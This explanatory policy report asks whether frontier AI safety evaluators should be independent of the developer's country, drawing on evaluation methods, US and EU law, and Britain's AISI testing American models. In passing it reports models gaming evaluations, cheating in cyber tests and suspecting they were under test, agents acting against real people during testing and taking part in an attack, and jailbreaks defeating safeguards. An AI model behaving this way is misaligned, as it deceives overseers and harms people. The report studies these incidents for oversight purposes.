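# Should frontier AI safety evaluators be independent of the developer's nation?

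## What a safety evaluation is, and what national independence could mean

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A safety evaluation tests what such a model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm, or how well its safeguards work. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections, and governments use them to anticipate future risks. Few countries have the people to run these tests, and some of the models are built in those same countries, so evaluator and developer often share a nation. A home evaluator is based in or answerable to the developer's country, while a foreign evaluator is based in and answerable to another. Whether a rule should require foreign evaluators depends on what an evaluation involves and what ties an evaluator to a country.

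### How an evaluation runs

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how its staff test a model. They first work out how a capability such as coding skill could lead to real damage, then write tasks that measure it. They run the tasks on older models or on people to get a baseline. They settle the method and draft the report's main headings before the new model arrives, because the release date may leave little time afterwards. Once they have the model, they try to draw out its best performance with better prompts, software tools or extra training, a process called elicitation. Human experts then score the answers, or another AI model does so using a marking scheme that experts wrote.

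Some tasks are sets of questions that a computer can ask and mark in bulk. Others give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model or to break its safeguards. Uplift studies, which are slow and expensive, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute planned to start with automated tests that take a few days, then move on to several weeks of expert work where early results looked worrying.

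Scores depend heavily on the set-up, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives figures. When AISI raised the token budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR, a non-profit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could manage tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed the successes the model had gained by exploiting flaws in the tests. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, another evaluator, found little sign of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5's answers, but in 52% of the samples the model's written reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

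So a clean report means that one team, with one set-up and one budget, found nothing alarming. That is weaker than a certificate of safety, and AISI thought the science was too young to support one. Two honest teams can disagree, and a team that would rather not find a problem has many ways to miss it without drawing attention.

### Who runs the tests, and how far inside they get

Developers test their own models first. For outside checks, they can hire a firm or turn to a non-profit or government institute. Anthropic, for example, recently joined with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). These outside evaluators are all small. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) put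 METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20, against more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at AISI. Its guess was that a few hundred people did this work full time in specialised non-profits and government institutes. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money, but it has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before their release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that outsiders also audit developers, which means checking their safety claims and practices more broadly and using non-public information as well.

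How much an outside evaluator can find depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model queries and reads its responses, sometimes with its reasoning included or from a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. This can reveal dangerous abilities, but nobody can try every possible input, and the method has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Grey-box access adds the probability the model gives to each possible next word, some of its internal signals, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary queries miss. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and alter all of the model's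 internals. What evaluators can find also depends on how long they have. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had no more than a week, while an EU code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Deeper access increases the risk of leakage, in which secrets, model weights or dangerous findings escape through the evaluation. Anyone who copies the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out a model's size and design from the probabilities the model returns, and one who tests several companies' models can unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or by bringing evaluators on site. At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier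 AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, since March of that year, a handful of evaluators have worked for short periods inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Five ties to a country

A nationality rule selects or excludes evaluators by their country, but at least five different ties could make an evaluator belong to one.

Legal seat is the easiest to check. It is the country where the organisation is registered, and whose courts can therefore bind it. Brundage and colleagues note that the founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators formed in December 2025, are all in the United States or Britain, so a rule based on legal seat would leave an American developer with few evaluators to choose from.

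State funding or control is a narrower tie. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of a UK government department, and CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. A privately funded non-profit could be based in the same country as either without being under government control. A rule based on staff citizenship would apply to individuals, whoever employs them. It could keep an American at AISI from evaluating American models while allowing a French engineer at a Californian non-profit to do so.

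An evaluator may also depend on the developer's government for access, wherever the evaluator is based. AISI is based in and funded by Britain, yet in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The US government had reversed its position by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

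A state also has an interest in its developers' success, which can bring jobs, tax revenue, military advantage and prestige, and it can write that interest into an evaluator's mandate. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's duties include both testing models for dangers to national security and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. (The new name follows the US government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) discusses.) In a presentation in March, NIST (2026) listed support for the adoption of American AI abroad among the centre's focus areas. This doesn't prove that CAISI has softened a result, but it does mean that the office that looks for faults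 in American models also has the job of helping them spread.

### Money from the developer is a separate problem

Unlike the five ties above, which concern a country, financial independence concerns the developer, and an evaluator can have one kind of independence without the other. Kalkar and colleagues point out that outside evaluators typically get access when the company invites or pays them, and that the company controls the terms in both cases. The danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a great deal to lose by upsetting its client, and it could be auditing work it had helped design. A foreign auditor earning the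 same fees would have had the same reasons to keep quiet.

AI has a milder example of a foreign evaluator that depended on a developer. Masakhane, an African research community, designed a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits, and several co-authors were affiliated with a model provider. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and rated Uhura's independence as partial. They call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing and model access. The evaluators must also have the means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. Adan and colleagues never rated a project as more than partly independent when its evaluators controlled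 the test's design but others held the infrastructure, though they concede that this result follows partly from their definitions.

An evaluator free of pressure and payment can still be biased. Home-country bias is a tendency to judge work from one's own country more favourably than equal work from elsewhere. Affiliation bias is a tendency to judge work by the institution it comes from, or by the judge's own tie to that institution. A nationality rule might help with home-country bias, but it would not stop a British tester from trusting a famous Californian laboratory because of its name, or because half her former colleagues work there.

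### The case for a nationality rule

The argument that foreign evaluators would make results more credible rests on four premises:

1. Home evaluators lean towards their own country's developers, or come under pressure to do so.
2. Foreign evaluators do this less.
3. The gain in honesty exceeds the loss in access, skill and secrecy.
4. The audience will believe a foreign evaluator's result more.

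Pressure on home evaluators is easier to find than pressure that favours the nation's own companies. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, NIST held back a finished red-teaming study to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. One of the red-teamers confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the study never came out. A government can evidently silence its own testers, but on this account the motive was domestic politics, not protecting an American firm from foreign competition.

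A foreign evaluator's own country may also have a stake in the result. A rival government may want the model to fail, and a friendly one may want to stay on good terms with the developer. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. This gives AISI a reason to avoid offending them. The argument for national independence therefore requires a neutral evaluator, meaning a foreign one whose own country has no strong stake in a good or a bad result. It is not obvious which country with enough skilled testers would qualify.

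Foreign evaluators face obstacles that domestic ones do not. Chinese law requires official approval before certain data leave the country, and American export controls and investment reviews can keep AI technology from "countries of concern". Brundage and colleagues list both among the barriers to foreign auditors, along with language and rivals' unwillingness to cooperate. State testers also draw on their own government's secret knowledge of weapons and attackers, which few governments would share with a foreign team. Tests can also go wrong, and a government may tolerate an accident more readily from its own testers than from foreign ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after AI agents took sustained action against real people, an episode it discusses in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

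Whether people believe an evaluation depends largely on who they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that evaluations of another country's systems could calm a race by building trust that every side is keeping to an agreement to go slowly. The audience there is a rival government, which has good reason to discount an evaluator from the developer's own country. For a different audience, the American public, Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% would entrust the making of AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts", but this figure does not separate domestic experts from foreign ones.

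### A worked example

A hypothetical example illustrates the trade-off between honesty and access. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and safe models always pass. An evaluator from the developer's country detects 80% of unsafe models but suppresses a quarter of those findings, so it reports 60% of unsafe models as unsafe. A foreign evaluator suppresses nothing but has less access, so it detects and reports only 50%.

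Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is unsafe once it has a clean report. Let *p* be the chance that the model is unsafe before any test, *d* the detection rate and *s* the share of findings that the evaluator suppresses. An unsafe model then slips through with probability *m* = 1 − *d*(1 − *s*), and

P(unsafe, given a clean report) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

The home evaluator's *m* is 0.4, and the foreign evaluator's is 0.5. If both test the model and their errors are independent, an unsafe model gets two clean reports with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe.

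| Who gives a clean report | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Home evaluator | 80 | 800 | 80/880 = 9.1% |
| Foreign evaluator | 100 | 800 | 100/900 = 11.1% |
| Both, errors independent | 40 | 800 | 40/840 = 4.8% |

A clean report from the home evaluator is more reassuring than one from the foreign evaluator, even allowing for cover-ups. The home evaluator detects and reports 60% of unsafe models, so the foreign evaluator would have to detect 60% to match it, whatever the value of *p*. If the foreign evaluator detects only 50%, replacing the home evaluator outright would be an improvement only if the home evaluator suppressed more than 37.5% of its findings.

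An audience that wrongly thinks the home evaluator hides half its findings will put the risk after a clean home report at 13.0%, and will trust the foreign report more. The assumption that safe models always pass also favors an evaluator from a rival country. If that evaluator wrongly failed one safe model in ten, a bad report would mean a 56% chance that the model was unsafe, rather than certainty.

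Adding a foreign evaluator to the home one works much better than replacing the home one, but the 4.8% figure assumes that their errors are independent, and evaluators share tools. Non-profits around the world have adopted AISI's testing tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and OpenAI asks those who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. Evaluators can still run different tests with the same tools, but an ability that stays hidden in one set-up may well stay hidden in a similar one.

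In the extreme case, the foreign evaluator detects only unsafe models that the home evaluator has also detected. Both miss 40 of the 200 unsafe models. The home evaluator detects the other 160 and suppresses its findings on 40 of them. The foreign evaluator detects 100 of the 160, including 25 of the 40 suppressed, provided that the home evaluator's choice of what to suppress is unrelated to how easy a fault is to find. That leaves 55 unsafe models among the 855 with two clean reports, or 6.4%. The improvement from 9.1% comes entirely from exposing suppressed findings. If the home evaluator suppresses only the faults that are hardest to find, and the foreign evaluator finds only faults that are already public, the figure stays at 9.1%.

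## What laws, standards and company commitments require of evaluators

American lawmakers have begun to require outside checks of frontier developers. They define independence by an evaluator's ties to the developer or the AI industry, with almost no regard to the evaluator's country. European law comes closer to requiring foreign evaluation, because it lets the European Commission test an American model without the developer's agreement. The Commission has that power because the developer sells in Europe, not because lawmakers wanted a foreign evaluator.

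### American laws and bills

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). California followed in September with SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June and introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July.

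| Measure | Status | Who needs an outside check | How often | Who approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Yearly | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | Nobody | Not applicable | A state agency |
| House draft | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Every six months | CAISI |
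| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Yearly | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment of safeguards | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | At least every six months | An Under Secretary of Commerce |

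The Illinois audit resembles a financial audit. The developer hires the auditor, who must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must list the staff involved and any conflicts of interest. The audit provisions set no conditions on the auditor's legal seat, foreign ownership, staff citizenship or security clearance.

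Legislators argued about who should qualify. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained that nothing would stop his "next-door neighbor" from auditing a developer, as WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported, and amendments then spelled out the qualifications. Didech, a lawmaker who defended the audit requirement, thought boutique firms and "large international accounting firms" could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The biggest accounting firms are networks of national partnerships, so a rule based on legal seat would count a firm's London partnership as foreign and its American one as domestic, even though they share a name and use many of the same methods.

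The Illinois audit is also narrower than a safety evaluation. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, and whether its internal controls work, but need not test any model. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the developer decides how much outside testing to have. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* makes the same point about similar wording in earlier California and New York laws. An Illinois audit by a foreign firm would therefore not guarantee that anyone from abroad had tested the model.

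The Act's security clause might also restrict foreign auditors. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may impose security protocols to protect its trade secrets or American national security. The Act gives examples, such as limits on copying and a requirement to read documents on site, but doesn't limit developers to these. A developer could argue that the clause lets it insist on auditors who are American citizens. The text doesn't settle whether it does, and the first audits are not due until 2028.

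Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to hire one. Designated organisations may charge market rates. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. The law doesn't mention nationality, ownership or clearance, but the four criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add a nationality condition when it writes the detailed rules.

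SB 813's definition of an auditor may matter more to foreign evaluators than the criteria do. It covers a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, so a French university or a British charity would fit. AISI is part of a government department and doesn't obviously fit any of these categories, so California may be unable to designate it, even though it is the best-funded foreign evaluator.

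Both federal texts would license only verifiers that have shown they are independent of the AI industry. The FRONTIER Act would make applicants report their funding and check their own leaders and staff for ties to the industry. A verifier funded entirely by its own government could pass that test, whether the government was American or Danish. Neither text requires an official to make any finding about nationality before granting a licence, though both leave much to later regulations. The bill would make privately held developers name anyone who owns 5% or more of them, but it contains no matching duty for verifiers.

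Three details of the bill would make foreign participation easier, though none would override export controls. First, it defines a verifier as an organisation operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". This is a stock phrase for the reach of Congress's powers, but it would cover a London firm with a client in San Francisco. Second, a licensed verifier could subcontract part of an assessment to specialists who meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality, so a foreign team could take part without its own licence. Third, any security restrictions a developer places on a licensed verifier would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. That clause doesn't mention national security, although the bill's provisions on the yearly compliance audit do.

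The official who grants the licences would still have a stake in American success. Under the House draft, that official is the director of CAISI, whose duties would include ensuring continued American leadership in AI and evaluating the systems of "a foreign competitor". The later bill gives the job to a new Under Secretary in the same department. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives a home verifier good reason to report what it finds. But the bill would shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be the main penalty they faced.

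If the bill passed, this one office would decide whether a foreign organisation could lead the six-monthly assessments. A developer could still hire a foreign firm for the yearly compliance audit, which requires no licence. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives the Illinois law as an example of what the bill would displace.

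### How Europe can test an American model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate such a model if it has asked the developer for information and still can't tell whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. It can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, and can request the source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

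The European Commission, which is independent of the US government, could therefore compel OpenAI to undergo a test. None of the American measures gives a foreign evaluator comparable power. AISI cannot compel access, so either a developer or the US government can deny it. Only a developer can deny the Commission access, and it would have to pay a fine or keep its model out of Europe.

The Commission may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. They must have expertise in AI, be independent of every AI provider, and be able to work objectively. The Act requires the Commission to ensure fair geographical representation on the scientific panel, from which it can draw evaluators, but this rule does not compare an expert's nationality with the developer's. Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI*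 (2026).

Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not require evaluators to be foreign, and it produces foreign evaluation only for developers based outside the EU. Commission officials would be foreign evaluators of an OpenAI model but home evaluators of one from Mistral, the French developer. They are hardly neutral about the American model either, since the EU wants AI companies of its own, and many in Washington would read an unfavourable result as protectionism. The article lets the Commission investigate when something looks wrong, but it does not give it a routine right to test every model before release.

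The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers routine testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. The Code defines independence in terms of the evaluator's financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer. An American developer can therefore meet this requirement by hiring an American evaluator, such as California-based METR, though the Commission can still intervene.

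### What evaluators mean by independence

The evaluators' own standards also focus on ties to the developer. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, mainly covers who pays the evaluator, whether the evaluator owns shares in the developer, and whether the evaluator controls what it writes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. They also call for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on their clients.

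The rules focus on money because evaluators already have financial ties to developers. METR used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in an attack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, The Next Web reported, and the investigators used a model from the same family as the one in the attack. A foreign evaluator would have needed the credits just as much. The Illinois law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free credits on that scale would count as one.

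Brundage and colleagues discuss nationality mostly in their list of barriers to foreign auditors. They also say that auditors must be free of "commercial or political influence", and "political" could cover pressure from an evaluator's own government. But disclosure of fees and a cooling-off period do little to counter pressure from a minister who wants a national champion to succeed. The body they propose to oversee auditors, modelled on the American body that supervises company auditors, would also need a government to approve its standards.

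Kalkar and colleagues define neutrality more broadly. They say evaluators should not start with a preferred result or let their financial ties, employer or ideology determine which evidence counts. They treat bias as something to plan for even among honest experts, as forensic science has had to. They also cite other researchers' warning that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ideas about AI risk, which could produce a "monoculture". This supports using evaluators from outside those circles, but coming from another country is weak evidence that an evaluator is outside them, because many evaluators in London and San Francisco know each other.

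### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release. This extended the short placements that had begun in March. Within weeks, tension arose over whether the evaluators could publish their findings. Kalkar and colleagues think this tension threatens the evaluators' independence, and they also doubt that evaluators will always get enough time and information to support strong conclusions.

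Embedding evaluators at the developer could give them the deep access that most outsiders lack, but they would work on the developer's premises under terms the developer largely sets. A foreign evaluator who worked there for months would usually also need the host government's permission, so either the developer or the government could end the arrangement.

The case for foreign evaluators depends heavily on who controls publication. In the worked example, the foreign evaluator's only advantage was that it suppressed nothing, and that advantage disappears if someone else can suppress its findings. Under the Illinois law, the developer receives the audit report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and make other redactions it considers necessary to protect cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify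 them. State officials get the redacted version too. The developer would have the same control over a foreign auditor's findings as over an American auditor's.

The FRONTIER Act would take some of that control away from developers. Verifiers would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and officials could obtain the full text and challenge excessive redactions. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These rules would make it much harder for a developer to suppress a bad result, but the US government could still do so, and NIST's unpublished red-teaming study suggests that this risk is real. The bill provides no similar way to inform other governments, even though a dangerous American model would be available in many other countries.

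Kalkar and colleagues propose that every evaluation should produce a public statement of its scope, result and limits. The company could dispute the findings, but unresolved disputes would stay on the record. An evaluator who didn't get enough access could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not obtain a clean result by withholding material. This option would be especially useful to foreign evaluators, who are more likely to be refused access. In the worked example, a foreign evaluator with poor access had to pass any model in which it found no fault. If it could report that it was unable to tell, fewer unsafe models would receive a clean report.

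### Arguments for a rule on nationality

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explicitly argues for evaluation across borders when rivals have agreed to slow down AI development and want to check on each other. It calls for evaluators from the other side, who are foreign but far from neutral. A rule requiring American developers to use evaluators from a neutral country would need a different justification.

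The best argument for requiring evaluators to be independent of the developer's nation is probably that the usual tests of independence don't cover ties to governments. A verifier could own no shares in AI companies, employ none of their former staff and charge no fees that depend on results, and still need a licence from a department that promotes American AI. A foreign verifier with an American licence would have the same problem. To avoid it, the verifier would need a right of access that the American government could not withdraw, which in practice means a treaty or something like the EU's power over its own market.

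Competence is another argument for including foreign evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluation teams to have local expertise where the use of a model calls for it, and they warn that a finding from one jurisdiction or group of users may not hold for another. For example, a test in English by Californians is poor evidence of how well a model's safeguards work in Hausa or Bengali. This is a good reason to have foreigners on the team, but a much weaker reason to exclude Americans. It also applies less to testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, because that danger is much the same everywhere.

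The objections are mostly practical. A strict rule would shrink an already tiny pool of evaluators and exclude most of those who now know the models best. It would need a definition of nationality that covered multinational firms and mixed teams. Neutrality is even harder to define, because a country can suddenly acquire a stake in a developer by agreeing to host its data centres. Once nationality is a legitimate ground for choosing evaluators, governments can use it to exclude the ones they dislike, much as some arms treaties let a state refuse particular inspectors. If an American administration added a nationality condition to the rules for verifiers, it might well require them to be American.

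Adding a foreign evaluator to a home one would avoid some of these problems, and the FRONTIER Act could accommodate this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, and nothing in the bill would prevent a licensed foreign verifier from doing it. The government would already have the home verifier's report, and the foreign verifier would check for faults that the home verifier had missed or suppressed. But the bill does not require anyone to seek a foreign assessment, so this would happen only if the Under Secretary wanted one.

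## Britain's tests of American models, 2023 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most extensive example so far of a foreign government testing frontier models. It has published findings of serious faults in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026 the US government twice interrupted AISI's access to new models, and British ministers had no legal means of restoring it. AISI's record is some evidence that a foreign evaluator can report faults frankly, but it is much stronger evidence that the developer's government can cut off a foreign evaluator's access.

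### Voluntary access and the joint tests of 2024

AISI intended from the start to test models both before and after their release, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. By February 2024, three months after its launch, it had begun testing unreleased models. Developers gave it access voluntarily, and in return, its red-teamers help Anthropic and OpenAI make their models more secure.

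In April 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart, since renamed CAISI, agreed to test models jointly and to share research, access and staff. AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations that year, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Center for AI Policy recounts that when the testers gave Claude bioinformatics software, it matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, defeated Claude's safeguards in most cases. Raconteur reports that o1 did worse than an older OpenAI model at general reasoning and coding, did about equally well in biology, and had trouble with its tools.

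A US government institute put its name to an unflattering result about an American company. This is weak evidence against the premise that evaluators are lenient toward their own country's developers, because the two institutes worked together and nobody knows what the American one would have published alone. A foreign co-author may make a report harder to withhold, and the American institute's parent body, NIST, held back a finished red-teaming study at about the same time.

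AISI published most of its early work without naming the models. Raconteur counted 22 anonymised models, 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or carry out illicit tasks, and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, but only two detailed evaluations. By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 systems. It reported some improvements, including that its red-teamers now needed several hours, rather than minutes, to find a universal jailbreak. Governments and developers could use these results, but the public learned little from them about whether to trust a particular company. If the point of a foreign evaluator is that people will believe it, it has to publish its findings and name the developers.

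In 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of those simulations. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

### The June export order

The main events of the next few months overlapped.

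| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | It lets some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 25–28 July | Agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol act against real people during an AISI test |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its account of the incident |
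| By 9 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House wants new models kept from AISI until US officials have tested them |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most of its evaluations |
| 11–12 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has reversed its position, and the British government confirms it |

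Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has some of the safeguards removed. The June order gave no details of the national security concern behind it, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The order applied to foreigners on Anthropic's staff as well as customers abroad, and the company responded by switching off both models for everyone.

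The legal basis was export control. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even in a San Francisco office, which explains how an export order could reach Anthropic's employees. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he kept the right to reimpose "a license requirement", so the department had evidently used its power to require a licence before certain technology reaches foreigners. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

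This rule was based purely on citizenship. Read literally, it would have let an American at AISI use Mythos 5 but barred a British engineer who had helped build it.

The controls lasted 18 days. To have them lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a letter from Lutnick described in Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). A source at the company told Reuters that the weaknesses that worried the government were already public and patched. OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

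The order very probably cut off AISI's access to the two newest Anthropic models for almost three weeks, since its staff are mostly foreigners under American law and Anthropic had turned the models off anyway. The order did not affect access to Anthropic's older models or other developers' models, and AISI kept publishing. By 25 July, about six weeks after the order, AISI was running Mythos 5 with the developer's cyber safeguards switched off, which is deeper access than ordinary customers get. The US government had recently considered the same model too dangerous for any foreigner to use.

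### The September request and its reversal

The second, more deliberate interruption came when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, both reported this on 9 September. Anthropic restricted the model to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

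Two weeks later it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had made a general request of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan reports that a senior official gave Politico two reasons for it. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners. The second was "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

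The practical reason deserves some weight, and it did not require officials to think AISI incompetent or untrustworthy. A model that finds software flaws much faster than its predecessors gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government that expects attacks on its own networks has grounds to want that advantage. The US government had also just set up a system for reviewing such models. An executive order in June invited developers to offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, and the White House settled the details of the tests in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

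The second reason is a nationality rule that favours the home evaluator. The rule allowed British tests, but not before the American ones, and an evaluator who goes second may not get to test a model until after its release. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Once a model is on sale, AISI can still warn people about it, but can no longer help the developer fix a fault before the public is exposed.

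Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied Washington to change its mind, according to the Telegraph, and announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its early access. He partly credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

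AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same day, said the institute wanted to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort, not to mandate requirements for developers, and named its American counterpart as a partner. That is a sensible position for a research body with no regulatory powers, and also one would expect it from an evaluator that had just regained its access and could lose it again.

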